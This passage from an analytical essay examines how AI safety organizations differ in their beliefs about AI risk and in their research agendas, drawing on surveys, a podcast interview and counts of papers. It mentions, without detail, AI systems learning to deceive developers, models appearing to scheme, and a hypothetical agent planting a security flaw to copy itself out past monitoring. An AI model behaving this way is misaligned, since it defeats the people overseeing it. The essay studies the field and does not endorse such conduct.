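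### Later surveys that leave out employers

McLean interviewed 17 people between March 2023 and February 2024 and explored their reasons in more depth. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily disagree, since McLean counted only views that came up. Some worried more about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or people gradually losing influence. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, while four expected something quite different.

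McLean concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might think. But McLean chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which would make any field look divided, and did not compare employers. Nobody from MIRI took part, and nobody in Bensinger's survey named DeepMind, so neither source can be used to compare those two organizations.

In February 2026 the organizers of a summit on existential risk polled their invitees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. The questions differed, but a gap this large suggests that people sort themselves into the field as well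 as into organizations within it.

The organizers also asked where the field should put more resources. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents as a whole leaned very slightly toward less work on misaligned AI takeover, the founding concern of several organizations in the field. That lean came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. They may still think misaligned AI is the greatest danger but want the next researcher to work on a neglected one, as the portfolio argument recommends.

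One critic thought the summit poll partly measured the views of its organizers' own circle. The critic said they invited people who broadly shared their outlook, recommended memos by some of its central figures, and then reported agreement among leaders of the field. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent. The published results compare people with shorter and longer timelines but not people with different employers, so they don't show how much of the variation in beliefs is between organizations.

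Other recent polls have the same gap. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reported that alignment researchers generally did not think existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well. If they are right, the field's current mix of agendas falls short of a good portfolio. CaML, a research group, polled panels of 14 and 15 researchers in 2026 on questions such as whether safety benchmarks will become useless. One reader told the group that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what the poll's terms meant.

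In July 2026, staff at AI companies signed a petition calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. A copy of the signatures made that month by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. These counts don't show how common the view is at each company, because staff who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen the petition, or worried about their jobs.

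### The head of DeepMind's safety team

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, in December 2025 that he had seen no compelling argument that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. He does think this outcome is plausible enough to justify his career. His view differs from that of most people in AI safety, who, according to the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, think it will probably happen unless there is a massive effort to prevent it.

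One common argument is that developers will accidentally reward AI systems for deceiving them. Shah accepts that this could easily happen. But he expects developers to train systems on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, so the systems would most naturally learn to cheat for a high score at the end of that time. Taking over the world requires much longer-term goals. Shah knows of no argument that rules out short-term deception developing into such goals, but he does not think this is the most likely result.

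He is also unconvinced by experiments in which current models appear to scheme. He thinks that in some the model is playing an evil AI from science fiction, and that in others it is protecting values its developers may have wanted it to have. But the good behavior of current models does not reassure him much, because his original worry was about systems whose reasoning people cannot follow, and he said current systems were not yet like that.

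DeepMind plans to monitor its AI agents as if they were untrustworthy employees. Shah said that if an audit found that one had tried to plant a security flaw so that it could copy itself out of the company, he would change his view a great deal, and he thinks many others would too. His example is more specific than anything MIRI has said about its threat model. It is also one-sided, because years without such a discovery would reassure him only if the monitoring was good enough to catch an attempt. The Hugging Face break-in happened seven months after he spoke, so his answer to it would help show how he responds to evidence.

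Shah has changed his expectations about timing very little. After each new wave of excitement about AI, he has still thought that AI able to match human AI researchers was perhaps a decade away. He says this is because events have gone roughly as he expected. Since at least 2019, he had assumed that developers would apply reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, to their most powerful models. He therefore had little reason to update when they did, though others were astonished. He said he would have updated if training on one kind of practical task had made models good at very different ones. A forecast should stay the same when the evidence matches it, so the lack of change does not by itself show inertia.

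Shah also gave a reason for not stating conditions in advance. A few years ago, many researchers wanted to add alignment papers to models' training data so that the models could help with alignment research. Researchers now tend to prefer removing them, because they might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or evade safeguards. A company that had promised to add the papers would now be committed to a bad policy. Shah's reason makes the lack of a stated stopping condition even weaker evidence of inertia, though a promise to reconsider after a certain result is much less rigid than a promise to follow a particular method.

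### Sorting, persuasion and pressure

Shah's beliefs resemble those in DeepMind's 2022 survey, whose respondents accepted many of the possible dangers but did not share Yudkowsky's confidence that they would be fatal. Staff and their leader might think alike because DeepMind attracts and keeps people with this outlook, as in Schneider's account of sorting. They might also have persuaded one another after they arrived, or some might have private doubts and go along with their colleagues. Each of these processes can cause a large share of the variation to lie between organizations.

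Suppose an organization's staff now give an average of 75 percent in public for its threat model, and the average among people entering the field is 50 percent. The three processes predict different answers at other times and in private:

| Process | Anonymous answer on the first day | Anonymous answer two years later | Public answer two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting through hiring | 75% | 75% | 75% |
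| Persuasion by colleagues | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Pressure to conform | 50% | 50% | 75% |

DeepMind and Bensinger both surveyed people who were already in their jobs, so their results cannot show whether staff held their organization's views before joining or were persuaded of them afterward.

Before Rohin Shah joined DeepMind, he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that he partially endorsed arguments that AI will be safe by default. His relative optimism therefore did not come from working at DeepMind, though the company may have found it attractive. Recording every new employee's views on joining would show how often such views predate the job.

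Average staff confidence in an organization's research agenda can rise simply because skeptics leave. To distinguish this from persuasion, organizers of repeated surveys would need to link each person's answers over time and include people who had left.

Such links make it harder to keep answers anonymous, especially in small groups. DeepMind protected its eight respondents by sorting every row, but this also prevented readers from tracing any one person's answers. An outside body could hold the linked answers and publish only averages. It could also ask every organization the same questions, since differences in wording make the existing surveys hard to compare.

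The evidence so far shows some sign of pressure. A researcher who discussed Bensinger's survey recalled giving lower estimates than usual to people who might have found high ones off-putting, and noticing this only afterward. The researcher had also felt uneasy giving high estimates even in a survey that was probably anonymous. Of the signatures that akrolsmir copied, 267 (24 percent) were anonymous. Some of those signatories may have feared their employers, and others may simply have wanted privacy. A company with a much higher share of anonymous signatories than others would be a good place to look for a gap between private and public beliefs.

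AE Studio found evidence to the contrary. Alignment researchers predicted very accurately how promising the rest of the community considered various research directions. If many people had been hiding doubts about those directions, their colleagues should have guessed less accurately. But AE Studio asked about the community as a whole, so pressure inside one organization could still lead staff to hide doubts about its threat model. People may also be worse at guessing what others believe about the danger itself. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five organizations would see more than a 10 percent chance of a drastically worse future because of unsolved technical safety problems. Among the safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organizations as their affiliation, 11 of 19 saw a chance that high.

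The pressure can also change quickly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post from Anthropic drew more than 110 million views. Afterward, researchers at AI companies may have found it easier or riskier to state high estimates in public. Anonymous surveys from before and after the post would show whether their beliefs had changed or only their willingness to state them.

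Persuasion is the hardest of the three to judge, because people may adopt their colleagues' views for good reasons. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who were least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with concepts from safety research. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry seek them out. Even if the arguments persuade people, that does not show the arguments are correct.

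Shah recalled that DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their views of safety over time. With perhaps one exception, they named an advance in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. People may not notice how much their colleagues influence them, so these answers could understate that influence. But MIRI also named GPT-4 among the developments that led it to take up policy work in 2023. Staff at two organizations with very different views of the danger seem to have responded to the same evidence by taking the problem more seriously.

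## What publications and maps of the field show

Publications show what staff spent their time on, which surveys of their stated beliefs do not. If organizations respond to evidence, the topics of their papers should change when the evidence does. The topics of safety papers as a whole changed a great deal between 2020 and 2025, but most of that shift could have happened without any organization changing its agenda.

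### Six years of conference papers

The largest count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which had a different purpose. It examined whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people and found that it hardly ever does. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named a Black community.

To find those papers, Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics. A language model classified each paper, based on its title and abstract, as mainly about safety, ethics, the reliability of ordinary systems, or something else. In a second pass, a model removed papers that treated safety as a side issue and assigned each remaining paper one of 19 topics, which Silva and Oduro arranged in seven groups.

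| Topic | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share, 2025 | Approximate number, 2020 | Approximate number, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% | 19 | 417 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% | 6 | 8 |
| Robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling | 18% | 60% | 6 | 770 |
| All safety papers | 100% | 100% | 34 | 1,282 |

The third row combines several groups, including attacks on language models, safeguards against those attacks, and training that makes models behave as intended. Silva and Oduro concluded that researchers had moved from trying to understand models to trying to attack or constrain them, and that agent foundations, once MIRI's main subject, had "almost disappeared".

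The sorting seems good enough to detect changes this large, since a second language model, from a different company, put 85 percent of papers in the same topic group. The definition of safety matters more than the sorting. Silva and Oduro counted only work on highly capable systems and left out most research on robustness. Another study of many of the same conferences used a broader definition, and only 27 percent of its safety papers are also in Silva and Oduro's safety class.

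The starting year, 2020, had only 34 safety papers, and Silva and Oduro mark any year with fewer than 50 as unstable. If three of the six papers on agent foundations had gone to a journal instead, the topic's share that year would have been about 10 percent. Given chance variation, the underlying figure could be between about 8 and 34 percent. Even 8 percent is far above 0.6 percent, so the share did fall, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

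The number of papers on agent foundations rose from six in the first year to eight in the last. Silva and Oduro found 37 in the whole period, so the four years in between averaged about six a year. Researchers kept publishing on the topic at roughly the same rate while the number of safety papers grew 38-fold. Interpretability papers grew 22-fold, but their share of safety papers still fell by two fifths.

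### How a topic shrinks when nobody changes

Suppose an organization writes 20 papers on one topic in each of two years. In the first year the field publishes 100 papers, so the organization's papers on the topic make up 20 percent. In the second year the field publishes 400, so they make up 5 percent. Someone who looked only at the shares might think the organization had lost interest in the topic. The drop is a composition effect, which is a change in the field's average that happens because members enter or leave, even though no member has changed.

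A field's share can fall for four reasons. Organizations may change what they write about, those that favor the topic may grow more slowly than others, some of them may close, and new organizations may work on something else. With figures for each organization, one can work out how much each reason contributed. Here is an invented field in which the topic is theory:

| Organization | Theory papers, first year | Theory papers, second year |
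|---|---|---|
| North | 16 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| South | 4 of 40 | 16 of 160 |
| East | 10 of 20 | Closed |
| West | Not yet founded | 12 of 200 |
| Whole field | 30 of 100 | 40 of 400 |

Theory's share of the field falls from 30 to 10 percent. The calculation uses the midpoint, 20 percent, as a benchmark. An organization with a theory share above the benchmark lowers the field's share when it shrinks or closes, and a new organization with a theory share below the benchmark lowers it when it enters the field.

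| Source of the change | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| North writes less theory | 0.25 × (30 − 40) | −2.5 |
| North's part of the field shrinks | (0.10 − 0.40) × (35 − 20) | −4.5 |
| East closes | −0.20 × (50 − 20) | −6 |
| West enters | 0.50 × (6 − 20) | −7 |

North wrote 40 percent of the field's papers in the first year and 10 percent in the second, for an average of 0.25 (first row). Theory made up an average of 35 percent of North's papers (second row). South has no row because its mix of topics and its share of the field both stayed the same.

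North is the only organization that changed its agenda, and its change accounts for 2.5 of the 20 points. If North had kept its old mix, theory would still have fallen from 30 to 11 percent of the field.

Even the first row can mislead. If one organization takes up theory while a similar one drops it, the two changes cancel and the total shows no change, so an analyst should also report each organization's change separately. An organization's mix of topics can also change because its staff changed, without any researcher switching topics. And a total near zero would fit both principled specialization and institutional inertia. It is more useful to compare publications in the years before and after a strong result, such as the failure of sparse autoencoders in DeepMind's tests. A group that relied on them and believed the result should have published less about them afterward, once papers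 already under way had come out.

Silva and Oduro published no figures by organization, so nobody can do this calculation for the real field from their study. But if the number of papers on agent foundations had stayed at six, growth in the total would have cut the topic's share to 0.5 percent, slightly below the actual figure. The growth of other topics is therefore enough to explain the whole fall. The same people may not have written the papers throughout, since MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team during this period and other groups may have made up the difference.

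Newcomers probably wrote most of the additional safety papers. The *Shallow Review*, a yearly survey of technical AI safety, estimates in its *Methodology* that the field grows by about 20 percent a year. At that rate, it would be two and a half times as large after five years, far short of the 38-fold increase in papers. The two figures cover different populations, and counts of the field miss people. According to one reply, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counted staff at organizations focused on safety, left out dozens of them. Still, a gap this wide suggests that many of the new authors work at universities or in ordinary company research groups, or that they have begun to describe their existing work as safety research.

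### Figures for particular organizations

Three other studies come closer to providing the figures needed for this calculation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, assembled 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 papers on AI ethics, up to July 2025. They started with a set of peer-reviewed safety papers and added papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The resulting collection covers more of the specialist groups' work than conference proceedings do, because those groups often publish elsewhere.

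Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared safety with ethics and did not report how topics differ between laboratories. They have released their data, so someone could use the authors' affiliations to assign papers to organizations and roughly measure change within the better-known groups. It would be harder to measure which groups entered or left the field. The 35 names came from earlier surveys of the field, so the list probably leaves out groups that closed early or had only just started.

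Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words such as "safety", "risk" and "ethics" in almost ten years of OpenAI's research publications and 424 articles from its website. In the web articles, "safe" and its variants rose from 24 uses in 2021 to 687 in 2024. "Alignment" reached 57 uses in 2022 and fell to 40 in 2024.

These counts can show that OpenAI's language changed, but a study of one company cannot distinguish OpenAI's own decisions from a shift across the whole field. Word counts are also a poor guide to topics because the same word can change meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule by which a program chooses its actions, and 122 times in 2024, when it often referred to usage rules and government proposals. The totals also depend on how much OpenAI published each year.

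The third study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), sorted the public safety research of leading AI companies by topic. It covers only one period, so it can serve as a baseline but cannot show change. It concluded that some approaches may progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities support them, which is a reason to want specialists outside the companies. The study also shows that automated counting can go wrong. Faulty code excluded some relevant papers from the first version, and a corrected version replaced it in September 2024.

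A proper test would need the papers of each organization, including those that no longer exist, sorted by the same rules for every year. No published study seems to have all of this.

### Agendas that ended, moved or continued

The *Shallow Review* catalogs research agendas rather than papers, so it can record when an agenda ends. In the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), Gavin wrote that the field's live agendas had "changed completely" in five years. This is not strong evidence against inertia, because the new agendas could have come from new organizations while the old organizations kept theirs. ARC, Redwood and Anthropic were all founded within those five years and brought agendas with them.

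*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* ended with a "graveyard" of inactive work. Several of its entries describe work that had moved:

- MIRI's Agent Foundations team had closed, but some of its members were still working on alignment elsewhere.
- David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge was in the graveyard, while the same list had a live entry for Krueger's laboratory at Mila, a research institute in Montreal.
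- OpenAI had dropped the name "Superalignment". One reader asked whether the team had gone too. A compiler of the list replied that related work was continuing in another OpenAI group with some of the same people, and the reader agreed that the agenda was still alive in the field.

The list of defunct efforts also included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI's AGI readiness team. Two more agendas, including Anthropic's work on supervising models through their written reasoning, had no visible activity but had not officially ended.

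If researchers continue an agenda after their team disbands, that is some evidence against inertia, because the team's routines are gone. But the compilers recorded only that some MIRI researchers still worked on alignment, which is much broader than agent foundations. Those researchers may have changed agendas when they changed employers.

Many agendas continued from 2024 to 2025, including ARC's search for formal explanations, AI control, work on having AI systems debate each other, and Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents, which had about three full-time staff in 2024. The entries for both years show that someone was still producing work, but not whether anyone had reconsidered it.

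Comparisons between editions are unreliable for other reasons too. The compilers split and merged categories each year, and they describe the 2025 set as specific to that year. The main division changed from understanding models versus controlling them in 2024 to methods that look inside a model versus methods that don't in 2025. The compilers also began to group agendas more by type of solution and less by the people who lead them, which may organize the subject better but makes a single group harder to follow. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the compilers searched harder.

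Some of the entries contain errors. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* warns that its compilers spent only about two hours on each agenda and are not specialists in most of them. They used language models for simple tasks such as extracting details from links. A reader from AE Studio found that the three publications in the company's entry had working links but invented titles, and that a critique listed there did not seem to exist. The number of publications was right, so a count would be unaffected, but the titles would mislead anyone using them to decide whether AE Studio had changed topic. The reader did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

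### How many agendas address each problem

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives a rough picture of how the field's research agendas are spread across problems. It takes thirteen core problems from a list that the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) published in 2023 and counts how many agendas might help with each. An agenda can count toward more than one problem.

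Twenty-nine agendas address the danger that a system's goals will generalize badly to new situations. Twenty-six address superintelligent systems that could fool their human supervisors, and 24 address the difficulty of specifying human values. These three problems account for 79 of the 128 matches between agendas and problems. Only six agendas address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction. One addresses the worry that any action drastic enough to prevent a catastrophe might require dangerous AI, and none addresses the possibility that such an action would require a plan too complex for people to understand.

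A problem with few listed agendas is not always neglected. The compilers leave out policy and activism, so the three agendas listed for the problem of somebody else deploying an unsafe superintelligence first do not include MIRI's campaign for a halt. The compilers also matched agendas to problems by guessing what each agenda would achieve if it succeeded.

The count's main defect as evidence for the portfolio argument is that it doesn't show how many people work on each agenda. The 2025 edition estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting existing models through further training, which it treats as one area. The 2024 edition put another agenda at half a person. A problem with 29 small agendas could have fewer researchers than one with a single large agenda.

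DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that too many people were trying to reverse-engineer neural networks. The same edition lists 33 publications on reverse engineering and 44 on sparse autoencoders and similar methods, but only three on "pragmatic interpretability". It covers the year to the end of November 2025, just before DeepMind announced its change of approach, so the announcement had not yet affected the count.

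This supports the team's impression, but less strongly than the ratio of 77 to 3 suggests. The compilers used other categories for 11 publications on detecting lies, 11 on monitoring particular concepts and 15 on steering a model's behavior. Much of that work also uses a model's internals for a practical purpose. If it all counts as pragmatic, the ratio is closer to two to one. Neither ratio shows whether reverse engineering had too many people, because that depends on how much one more researcher would add.

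### Whether groups use one another's results

The portfolio argument also requires AI developers, and groups working on other dangers, to use what specialists find. The most direct evidence that they do is a statement by Shah, the head of DeepMind's safety team, that Redwood's work was the most useful outside research to DeepMind. DeepMind has also adopted Redwood's central assumption in its plans for monitoring agents. A user's testimony is better evidence than a citation, which may be only a courtesy. But Shah's statement compares Redwood only with other outside groups, so it does not show how much outside research DeepMind uses.

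The *Shallow Review* shows some methods spreading. In 2024 its entry on testing control measures listed Redwood and four individual researchers, though Apollo Research, another nonprofit, also had work on control. The 2025 edition lists 22 publications on control in a single year. OpenAI's Superalignment team published a method for using weaker models to supervise stronger ones in December 2023. By the end of 2024 the review linked several DeepMind researchers to that method, and the 2025 edition still listed new work on it, long after OpenAI had disbanded the team. Sparse autoencoders spread further, to all three large companies and many universities.

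ARC's work does not seem to have spread in the same way. The 2024 entry on its agenda lists six people, apparently all from ARC. This may be because the theory is unfinished, and others have little to use until ARC can explain a small trained network. So the field would get little from ARC's work if ARC closed now, whereas other groups would continue Redwood's work on control if Redwood closed.

Close contact does not guarantee that results spread. Redwood's early work on adversarial training had little influence on the similar filters that Anthropic built later. In each case where a method did spread, researchers could try it on existing language models within weeks. The portfolio argument is therefore stronger for groups that develop experimental methods than for groups that contribute a theory or a warning.

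Citations would allow a more systematic test, but none of these studies counts how often safety organizations cite one another. The count would have to adjust for how many papers each organization publishes. As an invented example, suppose a small group writes 5 percent of the safety papers that other groups could cite, but receives 2 percent of DeepMind's citations to outside safety work. DeepMind then cites the group 0.4 times as often as the group's output would predict. That could be reasonable if the two work on unrelated problems, but it would be more worrying if they work on the same one.

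A specialist group that never cites its rivals' findings may resemble the stubborn, poorly informed researchers in Zollman's simulations, even if its own papers are widely cited.

Someone could adapt Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method to measure how much AI safety groups engage with one another's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read papers on AI safety and AI ethics and score, from 1 to 4, how directly each paper engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. By these scores, 95.4 percent of papers did not engage substantially with the other field. Of the remaining 163, they judged that 59 made a real attempt to connect safety and ethics and 32 were mainly hostile. Safety groups would probably score higher because they have more in common with one another than with AI ethics researchers. But the result shows that two communities can study overlapping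 problems for years and rarely discuss each other's work.

### What publications leave out

How much work a survey finds on a research agenda depends heavily on which publications it counts. Silva and Oduro found only two conference papers in six years whose main topic was AI control, while the *Shallow Review* found 22 publications on it in one year. A few more control papers may be among the 18 that Silva and Oduro's model classified as monitoring. Most of the difference is probably because they excluded preprints, workshops, journals and company reports, while the *Shallow Review* includes preprints and blog posts. Someone who looked only at conference papers would therefore see very little work on AI control, which is Redwood's main agenda.

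Some work is never published, including most of MIRI's 2017 program and any projects that OpenAI's prepublication review discouraged. The *Shallow Review* uses only public information and, by its own account, mostly captures problems that are easy to write papers about. Exploratory projects without a manifesto are likely to be missing, which makes the field look more settled than it is.

Papers also appear late. A team that abandons a method in March may still be presenting papers about it in December because it submitted them before the change. Dating changes of agenda by publication therefore makes organizations seem to respond more slowly than they do. Plans and announcements can make them seem to respond faster, since a group can announce a new direction long before its daily work changes.

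Organizations sometimes change the labels on their work without changing the work itself. Wilfley and colleagues compared OpenAI's website with archived copies and found that a 2023 article, "Planning for AGI and beyond", was originally tagged "Safety & Alignment" but is now tagged only "Safety". A count based on today's tags would find less alignment work in 2023 than OpenAI reported at the time. Small groups also rename themselves. The 2024 review listed one group under its founder's name and "agent foundations", although it had already begun to call itself Dovetail Research. Analysts can avoid some of these mistakes by using archived pages and sorting papers by their full text.

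Even a complete record would show more about agendas than about threat models. Researchers may study interpretability because they expect an AI to deceive its makers, because they want to catch ordinary faults, or because they find neural networks interesting. Silva and Oduro found that 37 percent of safety conference papers describe no harm in their abstracts, so a reader of those abstracts could not tell which danger the work was meant to prevent.
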